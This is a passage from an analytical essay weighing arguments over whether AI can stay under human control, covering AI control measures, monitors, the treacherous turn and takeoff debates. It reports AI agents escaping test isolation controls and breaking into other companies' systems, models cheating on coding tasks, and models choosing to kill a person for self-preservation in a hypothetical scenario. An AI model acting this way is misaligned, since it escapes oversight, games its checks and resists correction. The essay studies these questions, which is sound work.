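They find a similar lag in AI. In earlier work they collected about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child, and most still used decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that tests miss. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate when the company tested it, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

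Popular products can spread faster than that, but the number of users can overstate how much people use them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, a long time in AI, so they are better evidence about how to measure adoption than about its current level.

Slow adoption matters for control because it gives people time. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", which makes the speed of laboratory progress less worrying. They apply this even to recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly improves its own design, because many limits on the system's power lie outside it and no change to the design removes them. They don't rule out something like Good's explosion in AI methods, but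 they deny that the rest of the world would have to move at the same speed.

This argument is weakest where users of AI need nobody's cooperation. An attacker does not have to reorganise a factory or satisfy a medical regulator, as the two men themselves later pointed out. AI companies are another exception, and a more important one for the early warnings. A company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready, without having to persuade customers. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter were worried about this use.

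### Power instead of intelligence

Good and Bostrom compared the intelligence of machines with that of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think this comparison is confused and that we should worry about power, the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to people before technology, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. In their view, AI is another such tool, so the relevant contest is between an AI and people who also have AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

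Narayanan and Kapoor divide the route to loss of control into two steps. As AI systems become more capable, they may acquire more power, and powerful systems may then act against human interests. People who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about stopping the first step, so they focus on preventing the second through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep growing but do not want to depend on alignment, so they focus on the first step and try to prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

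For this to work, Vinge's prisoner must not be able to talk his way out or win by speed alone. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They are not impressed by experiments in which a model talked people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. They think speed decides few things outside games such as chess. Where it does matter, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the part that must be fast and leave people in control of the whole.

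The predictions are useful because someone could test them and find them wrong. But persuasion is only one way for an AI to escape containment. In July 2026, models broke out of an OpenAI test by getting around the isolation controls, without having to persuade anyone.

The idea of people acting with the help of AI assumes that the AI is really helping, so some of the alignment problem comes back. The essay suggests, among other things, that simpler, more reliable systems could oversee more capable ones. This would address the problem if a simple system can recognise what a much more capable one is doing, but nobody can assume that it will.

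### Many kinds of control, and reasons to use them

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that most discussion of control concerns two extremes. In one, developers align a model and leave the safety decisions to it. In the other, a person approves every action, which either turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a cheaper, less safe competitor. Between these extremes, they list audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, access limits, formal verification and designs that let people reverse what a system has done. Engineers already use most of these on other technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an increasing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

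Something still has to make companies use these methods. The essay relies mainly on the market, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying, and on regulators to fill the gaps. Its main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, did best. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was about to shut down when the essay was written, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The essay also gives social media as a counterexample. Companies neglected safety, competition from TikTok increased the pressure, and regulators reacted slowly. It is easy to tell when a car has caused a crash, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to their users.

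They answer the worry about competition the same way. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, and stopped when regulation made them bear the cost. The essay expects no strong race between countries to adopt unsafe AI, because accidents mostly hurt the careless country. It compares AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons.

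That comparison works for the adoption of AI products, but the employees in 2026 feared a race to develop stronger models. Narayanan and Kapoor say they worry less about that race. They also exclude military AI, because it involves secret capabilities and deserves its own analysis. This limit is sensible for one essay, but it leaves out the use that troubled Wiener most.

Their treatment of alignment is the most direct reply to Bostrom. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a similar case. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. A risk that is speculative in this sense still deserves attention, and they make reducing the uncertainty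 a main goal of policy.

Some sceptics doubt the risk because organisations do not hand great responsibility to untested machines. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a machine that pursued its goals this way would never get far enough to take over the world's resources.

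Bostrom's treacherous turn answers this kind of reassurance, since a system waiting for more power would behave well in all its earlier jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that people can examine the inside of a model, use other AI to detect deception, and put further defences between the model and anything important. In the 2025 guide, they went further and wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this claim and five of their others.

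### Preparing for harm or keeping AI scarce

Narayanan and Kapoor expect powerful AI to spread, so they want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They reject non-proliferation policies, which limit how many people can obtain the technology. Examples include export controls, licences, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

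They think non-proliferation is impractical, because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to get the same result. They also think it is dangerous. If a handful of companies supplied everyone's AI, a flaw in one model could affect everything built on it, as worms once spread through the world's Windows computers. A policy that relies on scarcity also offers little protection if someone steals a model.

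Many of the resilience measures they propose would help in any future, including early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, compulsory incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They admit that other measures are a gamble. Encouraging competition and open models would put defensive tools in more hands, but it might also make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend these measures, with caution, and advise governments to be ready to change course. But a government that changes its policy on open models can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

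In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson took up their argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, largely agreeing with them about the economy but not about safety. He thought AI's dangers were abnormal because they emerge unexpectedly even for its developers, and that this justified extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied two weeks later in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they set out three criteria for calling an intervention extraordinary:

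- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that someone anticipates and not harm that has already happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention need not meet all three, but the more it meets, the stronger its justification must be. They rank voluntary testing before release low on this scale and consider American export controls on chips a modest step. Licensing every advanced model, or banning open ones, would rank much higher.

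They argue against going further partly because of the effort it would take. Nuclear non-proliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military action, even though weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck. Open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would delay the spread of AI capabilities by only a few months.

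Kapoor and Narayanan also argue from the history of computing. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking. Automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match have been free for years, and defenders have benefited more than attackers because they have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a while when malicious software first began to spread by itself, and that teenagers brought down major websites.

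Against biological weapons, they would rather intervene at the steps that follow a chatbot's advice. Companies could screen synthetic biology orders, governments could track dangerous materials, and trusted experts could try to get past both. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

Such measures are sensible for most harms, but the early warnings are about an unusual kind. Waiting for harm to happen is reasonable when people can learn from the first case. If the first case is a permanent loss of human control, it is too late to apply the lesson. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for precaution if the justification is strong enough, so they have not ruled out action against such a danger, but they put the burden of proof on the people who want precaution.

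They also admit that governments have done little. Resilience needs legislatures, agencies and local institutions to work together, and they describe the American federal government as poor at this. Schools, hospitals and power grids still have weak defences. Even on transparency and auditing, which their opponents also support, they saw no concrete federal action. This counts against step 2 of the obsolescence argument, at least for the United States, because two of the leading believers in ordinary governance are describing something that mostly does not exist yet.

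### The revisions of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, they published a long reassessment in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. Experts had disagreed about what caused the summer's incidents. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment that would get worse as agents learned to reason covertly, while many security professionals blamed companies for neglecting basic precautions.

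Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the security professionals that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but disagree with them about the future. They write that the security of AI agents is not a solved problem and that more capable agents will need better methods. They call this field AI control, meaning measures outside the model, whereas alignment changes the model itself. They also think better agents could plausibly give attackers an advantage over defenders in cybersecurity, and that this possibility calls for urgent action before anyone can be certain.

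They then acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, before wide deployment, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underplayed jaggedness, AI's tendency to be much better at some things than at others, which led them to underestimate how quickly it could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

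They deserve credit for saying so, because these points are important. A year earlier, they had summed up their thesis by saying that risks arise at deployment, but undeployed models then broke into other companies' systems. They had expected companies to control AI out of self-interest, but OpenAI did not use existing control methods. Jaggedness weakens the reassurance that society will have decades to adapt, because an AI can become dangerous in one field while still unimpressive in most others. Control no longer looks easy to them either, and they now write that people will be able to control more capable agents only "if we invest adequately in control interventions".

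They maintain that many of their distinctive claims have held up. The most important is what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually and give people a chance to respond. The rogue agents became widely known while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was small. They also still think safety work should identify specific dangers, such as hacking, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. They do not accept that an agent outside human control is catastrophic in itself.

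The evidence for continuity is real but limited. People can only detect agents that leave traces, so finding clumsy ones can't show that there are no skilful ones. Even the clumsy ones went unnoticed for weeks, according to The Indian Express. The best defence of the hypothesis is that skill should develop gradually, so people would catch many half-competent agents before a fully competent one appeared. That is plausible if AI improves smoothly at deception and hacking. But jaggedness is a reason to doubt that it will, and the hypothesis's proponents have just conceded that they underrated jaggedness.

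The word "normal" is not always reassuring. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, takes its title from a sociological term for failures that complex systems can be expected to produce eventually.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe themselves as "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability, given the right investments and policies. This is a weaker claim than step 3 of the obsolescence argument, that humans will be able to govern much stronger AI. Their claim depends on those investments and policies, so Wiener could have agreed with it in 1960.

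They want investment in finding better methods for controlling agents, turning the known methods into usable tools, and changing how companies are organised so that people use those tools. They think an extra dollar would do more good here than in alignment. Mueller trusts existing law to correct errors, but they want policymakers to make it clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also want standards for how the companies govern themselves, to pace frontier development. None of this would stop a malicious user, who can leave the controls off, so society would still need its other defences.

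They do not claim that the companies will make these changes. They write that whether the public anger of 2026 changes how AI companies behave is still an open question and "a test of the usefulness" of their framework.

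## The case that events have refuted the early warnings

Narayanan and Kapoor leave the verdict on their own framework open, but David Sacks thought as early as August 2025 that events had refuted the early warnings. Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong." The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post under the title *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

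Sacks was writing about the fast takeoff scenario, in which the leading AI improves itself, leaves every competitor behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. He saw the opposite happening, with the leading models scoring similarly on the standard tests and companies repeatedly overtaking one another, which should be impossible once one of them has taken off. Models were also specialising, some in coding and some in mathematics, and none was becoming all-knowing. He added that AI still did not set its own goals, since people had to prompt it heavily and check the results.

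He called this situation "Goldilocks". He expected five strong American companies and cheap open models to create a balance of power between people with different AIs, with no single machine ruling everyone. But he wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended.

If a takeoff leaves everyone else far behind, and nobody is far behind, then no takeoff has happened. But this doesn't rule out a future takeoff, because the competitors would also be close together the day before it started.

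A later version of the case is about how AI behaves. Gyges (2026) wrote *AI Isn't That Dangerous* for people frightened by the news that November. Gyges argues that AI "pretty much does what people tell it to do", and that smarter models are better at working out what people really want. The agents that broke into other companies had been told to hack and hacked the wrong targets. People can also unplug an AI they are unhappy with, because it needs electricity, hardware and round-the-clock maintenance from humans.

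Gyges's essay claims that obedience was supposed to be a hard problem but isn't really, or maybe no longer is because the work on it succeeded. The difference matters because if the problem was never hard, the early writers were mistaken, but if people solved it, Gyges is making the obsolescence argument, including step 3.

Both arguments depend on what the early writers actually predicted, and some of their predictions have done much better than others.

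### Machines that surpass experts

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, went to a conference in 2015 where Bostrom and others discussed AI risk. He came away worried that a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) writes that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He had expected computer scientists, banks and insurers to be preparing if AI were going to be so important, and he now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he had assumed. He is conceding that AI matters enormously, not that every warning about it is correct. Matthews works for a grant-maker that funds research on AI risk.

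Machines have surpassed experts in some important fields. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics, by working with Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer responded that superintelligence was arriving and that upcoming models could automate AI research.

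A critic who thought AI would stay below expert level in difficult intellectual work was wrong. A sceptic can fairly answer that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check a proof, and that nobody has built the machine Good wrote about, which beats everyone at everything.

### One project far ahead

The most detailed early argument about takeoff was between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson listed factors that affect how far the leader in a technological race gets ahead. The gap narrows if competitors can find out what the leader is doing and copy it, and shared standards and designs make copying easier. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to have such different designs that they could hardly share anything, so a system's improvements to itself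 would stay with that system.

Hanson was closer to the truth. The leading companies build similar kinds of model and learn from each other's products. In August 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5* described how competitors can train their own models on a released model's answers, reverse-engineer its design, or use it to do their research faster. This explains the clustering that Sacks noticed much better than any general law against takeoffs would.

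Yudkowsky did better on specialisation. He took Hanson to be predicting many specialised AIs, though he warned that he might have misunderstood. He thought this as unlikely as an economy that could manufacture toasters but not light bulbs. Today's frontier models are general, and the same model can write software, prove theorems and look for security flaws. The specialisation Sacks described is mostly a difference of emphasis.

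Mowshowitz also warned against judging the race by the models on sale. A company with an exceptional model for coding and research might prefer to keep it to itself, since competitors could use it too if it were released. Sceptics reply that anyone can defend a failed prediction by imagining a secret lead, which is a fair objection unless there is some evidence of one.

By September 2026 Sacks was describing a different market. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that they had a "duopoly" and that they claimed recursive self-improvement was widening their lead. He added that he could not see what they saw in their laboratories. He had allowed for this sort of change a year earlier. It is still far from the 2008 scenario, because there are two leading companies and the best open models are only months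 behind. Even a large lead might not last. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) pointed out that Google entered a search market that had seemed settled.

The prediction of a single runaway project has so far failed, but not all the early warnings included it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) expected a "soft takeoff", with many parts of society adapting together, and still took the possibility of a rogue AI seriously. Wiener's warning did not depend on a race.

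### Machines that take orders literally

Writers on AI risk often used to illustrate it with genies. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone asks a wish-granting machine to get their mother away from the centre of a building, and the machine throws her out of it. In 2017 his colleague Nate Soares used the example of Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it keeps going until the room floods. Soares called the broom "pretty realistic" by the standards of fictional AI.

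Matthew Barnett observed in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4, unlike the broom, generally did what people meant, even when their words left a lot out, and gave sensible answers to moral questions. He concluded that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI should now consider alignment easier than they once did.

MIRI researchers objected that they had never doubted a powerful AI would understand human values; the hard part was making it care. Barnett agreed that they had always expected that difficulty, but quoted their work to show that they had also expected it to be hard to express human values in a form a machine could use, which has to be done before the machine can pursue them. Anybody can now ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get roughly the answer an ordinary person would give. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky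 had not expected AI to handle language so well so early.

Barnett is right that the prediction failed. That removes one reason to fear Wiener's bottle factory, because a modern AI would know that the owner doesn't want to go bankrupt. But the AI might still not act on that knowledge if its training had rewarded something slightly different. Barnett was careful not to claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

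### Machines that get around restrictions

Omohundro's chess robot broke into other computers because that would help it win. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the most serious of several cases in which AI has worked around a restriction to reach a goal. The online appendix to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, lists earlier, milder cases in which an Anthropic model regularly cheated on coding tasks and several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario. Yudkowsky and Soares call these signs of "alien drives".

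In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that every behaviour on the list is distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat and try to save themselves, and the models learned from what people wrote. They add that such behaviour is rare, given that millions of people use these systems every day. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they mention that their critics expect it to destroy the world.

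This is a convincing answer to the word "alien", but it is less convincing as reassurance, because societies need auditors and police to deal with distinctly human behaviour. Rarity is also less reassuring when companies run many agents. If something goes wrong once in 10,000 runs, a company that does 10,000 runs a day should expect it about once a day.

Gyges's point that the agents had orders to hack is a good reply to anyone who thinks they rebelled on a whim. But people also gave Omohundro's robot its goal, which was to win at chess. He predicted that a system would do forbidden things in pursuit of such a goal, and systems now do. Barnett and colleagues themselves count reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, among the most plausible future risks.

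There is much less evidence for the rest of Omohundro's prediction. He expected systems to gather resources and protect their goals by default, but nobody has caught a product in ordinary use carrying out a long plan to take power. Sceptics are right that this absence is evidence against the prediction, although systems too weak to complete such a plan would also have less reason to try.

### AI that speeds up AI research

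In the 2008 debate, Hanson tested the idea of an intelligence explosion against the career of the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools, which would help his team build even better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If self-improving tools could let a small group race ahead of the world, Engelbart's team was well placed to do it. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that the team fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community.

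Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart's tools did not improve his engineers' brains. He expected the real acceleration to begin when an AI understood AI research as well as human researchers do, since it could then improve itself.

AI now speeds up AI research, and its developers give it a growing share of the work. This part of Good's prediction has come true, but so far without an intelligence explosion. To his credit, Yudkowsky wrote in advance that it "would count as a hit against me to some degree" if researchers pushed a system smoothly up to average human ability while the system contributed little to its own design. Language models have developed in roughly this way.

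He also listed outcomes that should not happen. In one, researchers push an AI somewhat past the level of a very clever human, and it keeps improving smoothly. By December 2026, AI had outdone the best mathematicians on some famous problems, while progress from one model to the next still took months and required people, chips and a great deal of money. A sceptic can reasonably say that this looks a lot like that outcome.

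For now, his defenders can answer that today's models are very uneven and that people still direct the research, so AI has not yet reached the point at which he expected the jump. That answer gets weaker every year that AI does more of the research and no jump follows, and it would fail if AI did nearly all of the research and progress stayed smooth. Even then, a slower version of his theory could still be true, in which AI research speeds up severalfold over some years, and that might still be too fast for governments.

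### Failures before a catastrophe

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, "You can't count on warning, or time to react." Taken strictly, this means a warning might not come. Anyone who took it to mean AI would look harmless until a catastrophe happened was wrong, because the public has since seen many AI failures and no catastrophe.

Bostrom expected visible failures. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, he imagines a driverless truck crashing into traffic and a military drone firing on innocent people. Engineers respond by making the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude, "The smarter the AI, the safer it is". Then researchers release an AI with excellent test results, and it turns against humans "without warning or provocation" in what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

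Twelve years later, Gyges drew almost exactly the lesson Bostrom had imagined people drawing. The lesson could still be true, but Gyges cannot use the good behaviour of smarter models against Bostrom, who expected it too.

One detail of Bostrom's story has not matched events. His AI behaved well in its test environment, whereas real models broke out of theirs and left traces. Barnett and colleagues would find this encouraging. They point out that a wide range of power lies between an AI that can do nothing and one that can take over the world. Microsoft's power is somewhere in that range, since nobody could easily shut the company down, yet it could not conquer everyone else. They expect AIs to pass through the same range while people find and fix faults, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

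Yudkowsky and Soares think that the range does not help enough. They argue that engineers can only test their methods on AIs too weak to defeat humanity, and that those methods must then work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues ask why anyone should expect a sharp line between the two kinds of AI. There may not be one, but repeated correction still removes only the faults that people notice, and the same objection applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's continuity hypothesis.

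### Testing a warning about machines that do not exist

If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse under a 100-tonne lorry, a thousand cars crossing safely do not refute the warning. But if the engineer also predicted cracks at 10 tonnes, and a 10-tonne lorry leaves none, people should trust the engineer's theory less. Much of the dispute over the early warnings is about which of their predictions applied to the AI systems built so far, and which applied only to more powerful ones.

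Barnett and colleagues complain that the theory of AI doom makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, so its supporters can explain any outcome afterwards. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office, which is possible, but which nobody should believe without specific evidence. Hanson had made a similar objection in 2008. He argued that people should test new theories on familiar things before applying them to distant ones, because theories are far too easy to invent.

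Yudkowsky asked Hanson how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that an imaginary observer at that time might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule is a good defence against invented dangers, but anyone who followed it strictly would have missed an event as important as the rise of human intelligence, so it is a poor defence against dangers that really are new.

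The complaint is also too sweeping. Yudkowsky listed outcomes that would count against his view, and Barnett himself had found that MIRI's expectations about instructions did not fit GPT-4, so the theory must be at least partly testable. Barnett and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to supporters who treat each failed prediction as though it had never been made.

The good behaviour of today's models is strong evidence against the theory that AI will act like a literal-minded genie, but very weak evidence against Bostrom's treacherous turn. Suppose, purely for illustration, that models at today's level had a 95% chance of mostly obeying if AI stays obedient however strong it becomes, a 90% chance if Bostrom's theory is right, and a 20% chance if the genie theory is right. Someone evenly split between the optimistic view and Bostrom's should, on seeing the models obey, raise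 their confidence in the optimistic view from 50% to only about 51%. Someone evenly split between the optimistic view and the genie theory should raise it to about 83%.

That does not justify confidence in the treacherous turn. Evidence does not favour a theory if its rival predicted it equally well, so Bostrom's supporters need other reasons to believe in the turn. The sceptics have the same problem with systems beyond human ability, because "smarter is safer" has never been tested on them either.

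Forecasts on both sides of the debate deserve the same scrutiny. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five cases, including Omohundro's paper and a well-known attack on AI by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. A similar study today could include the Brookings forecast that there was plenty of time.

### Many AIs instead of one

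Competition is Sacks's best evidence, and it does make a single all-powerful AI less likely, but it is less clear that it makes people safer. A balance of power between people with different AIs works only if each AI serves its owner's interests. If companies train their models in similar ways, the models may have similar faults, and having five models instead of one would then offer little protection.

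In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a world of many AIs would not be reassuring, because biological brains could not adopt the AIs' improvements even if the AIs traded them freely with each other. He compared humans in that world to a country that nobody can invest in and that cannot use new technology. Hanson expected ordinary people and companies to share in the gains through trade. Nothing that has happened by 2026 shows which of the two is right.

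Competition also makes it harder to stop, because a company level with four others would lose its place if it paused for six months, while one far ahead could still lead. Sacks has used this argument himself. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he equated calls for better safety infrastructure with wilfully abandoning the race for AI dominance. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said of China that if "we just pause all development, they will race ahead". So he offers competition both as a reason not to fear AI and as a reason not to stop building it. The two reasons are compatible, but if he is wrong about the risks, the rivalry he welcomes would make the mistake harder to correct.

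Sacks answered in his September post that Anthropic and OpenAI should go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, since as the leaders they needed nobody's permission. He thought they also had selfish reasons to be careful, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack would expose the companies to enormous lawsuits. This argument is persuasive for products, where customers see the faults, but much less so for a model that a company uses only for its own research, because that model has no customers.

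Sacks also worries about an alliance between corporate and state power. He thinks this is the likeliest AI dystopia, and that having several strong companies makes it harder to achieve. Anyone who wants the leading companies to agree to slow down, with a government enforcing the agreement, needs to explain how to keep it from becoming the cartel that Sacks accuses them of wanting.

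## The case that governance is unproven and may be outrun

People who want the leading companies to slow down usually argue that controlling today's AI does not show that anyone can control much stronger AI, that AI may be getting stronger faster than people are getting better at controlling it, or both.

Either could be true without the other. If AI rose far above human ability and then stopped improving, people would have plenty of time, but their old safeguards might still fail. Or the old safeguards might work on every future system, but companies in a race might not take the time to install them. A slowdown would clearly give companies more time. It would help prevent safeguards from failing only if people can learn to control very strong AI by studying weaker AI, and advocates of a slowdown disagree about whether that is possible.

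### Power over something more powerful

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the 2014 warning with Hawking, spoke at a conference in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times, he said people will make entities far more powerful than humans and asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?"

Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people should not give machines so much power. Russell assumes that people will, which is reasonable while companies are racing each other. Keeping control forever is also harder than it sounds, because a safeguard with a 1% chance of failing in any one year has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a century. People can repair most safeguards after they fail, so this matters mainly if a single failure could end human control for good.

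Russell seems to think the question can be answered. He pointed his audience to proposals backed by Finland and Norway, whose leaders want compulsory tests before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail them.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote the most detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group disputes six theses it attributes to them: that AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control without alignment is enough, that governments can set "speculative" risks aside, and that governments need not prepare for distant risks.

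The group favors control as an early measure, while AI is close to human level, because even a mediocre control system gives people time to find something better. In the group's scenario, such a system is part of the reason humanity survives. But the group doubts that the same methods would contain a system far above human level.

It borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who says a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing will. Ordinary security works because people can assume that their spam filter is not plotting against them, that attackers will not spend a government's budget on them, and that no hacker will overthrow the legal system. A hostile superintelligence would break all three assumptions. A spy agency cannot rely on them either, so it also has to make sure that its own officers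 are loyal, which is roughly what alignment means for AI.

The comparison is good, but it doesn't favour alignment as much as the group thinks. Spy agencies also limit what each officer can see, because some disloyal officers pass every loyalty check. They use both methods, and a developer that relied on alignment alone would make the opposite mistake.

The group also sees no reason why human ability should be the limit in fields such as forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who forecast better than the professional pundits whom someone in 1980 might have thought the best possible, and teams with simple software did better still. A reader who mostly agreed with the group replied that human records tend to improve in smaller and smaller steps, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Neither pattern is much evidence about machines, which can grow in ways that brains can't.

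### The claim that failure is nearly certain

Yudkowsky and Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title literally. They argue that engineers grow a modern AI's goals through training rather than designing them, and that nobody understands training well enough to produce exactly the goals they want. They conclude that a superintelligence's goals would differ at least slightly from people's. It would have Omohundro's reasons to gain resources and resist correction, it would be able to win a conflict with humanity, and engineers would have only one chance to get its goals right.

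In a January 2026 essay quoted in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (thezvi, 2026), Amodei called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He also thought the pessimists had a hidden assumption that an AI would be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *on the adolescence of technology* replied that this was a carefully argued conclusion, not an assumption.

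A careful argument with several uncertain steps does not produce near-certainty. If an argument has four independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all four are right is about 41%, which is terrifying but far from certain. Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares's book can answer that the steps are not independent, and that there are many ways to fail and few to succeed. But they would still need to show that almost every way of avoiding catastrophe is closed, including governments stopping companies from building the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want governments to do that, so their near-certainty is about what happens if someone builds it.

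Someone can reject the obsolescence argument without relying on any of this. Nobody has shown that step 3 is true, and that is enough reason to doubt it.

### The boldest users and the steepest slopes

Narayanan and Kapoor expect cautious institutions to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project replies that they focus on the most conservative users, but the most aggressive ones set the pace. It gives the example of Grok, the chatbot of the social network X. In July 2025, X released an update that the group calls untested, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

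Even in cautious professions, some people adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. Hospitals still had no good AI for predicting sepsis, but 76% of doctors in a study the group cites used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. A hospital might take months to approve a new program, while a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot during lunch. Another study found that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Because such surveys count light users along with heavy ones, they are better evidence that AI use can bypass institutions than that AI has transformed medicine or law.

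The group cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model in their own research at once. Politicians and their staff can ask AI for advice, including on how to regulate AI. Armed forces buy their AI from civilian companies, and the US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four of them. The group expects this dependence to make the government reluctant to restrain the industry.

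Governments' reliance on AI is a more serious problem for governance than careless doctors, because governments are supposed to regulate AI. A government that relies on a company's model for its defence can still regulate the company, but will find it harder to order the model switched off.

The disagreement about speed limits is similar. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took two decades because gathering experience on real roads is slow and dangerous. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, so a machine that learned as efficiently would not need decades. The reader who raised the point about human records also objected to this answer, because teenagers may start with abilities that evolution took a very long time to produce and that engineers might not be able to copy into a machine.

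Both sides expect AI to improve continuously rather than in a sudden jump. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reassuring, but the AI Futures Project argues that continuous change can still be dangerously steep. It compares AI progress to the face of Mt. Everest, which is "gradual and continuous" but unsafe to ski down.

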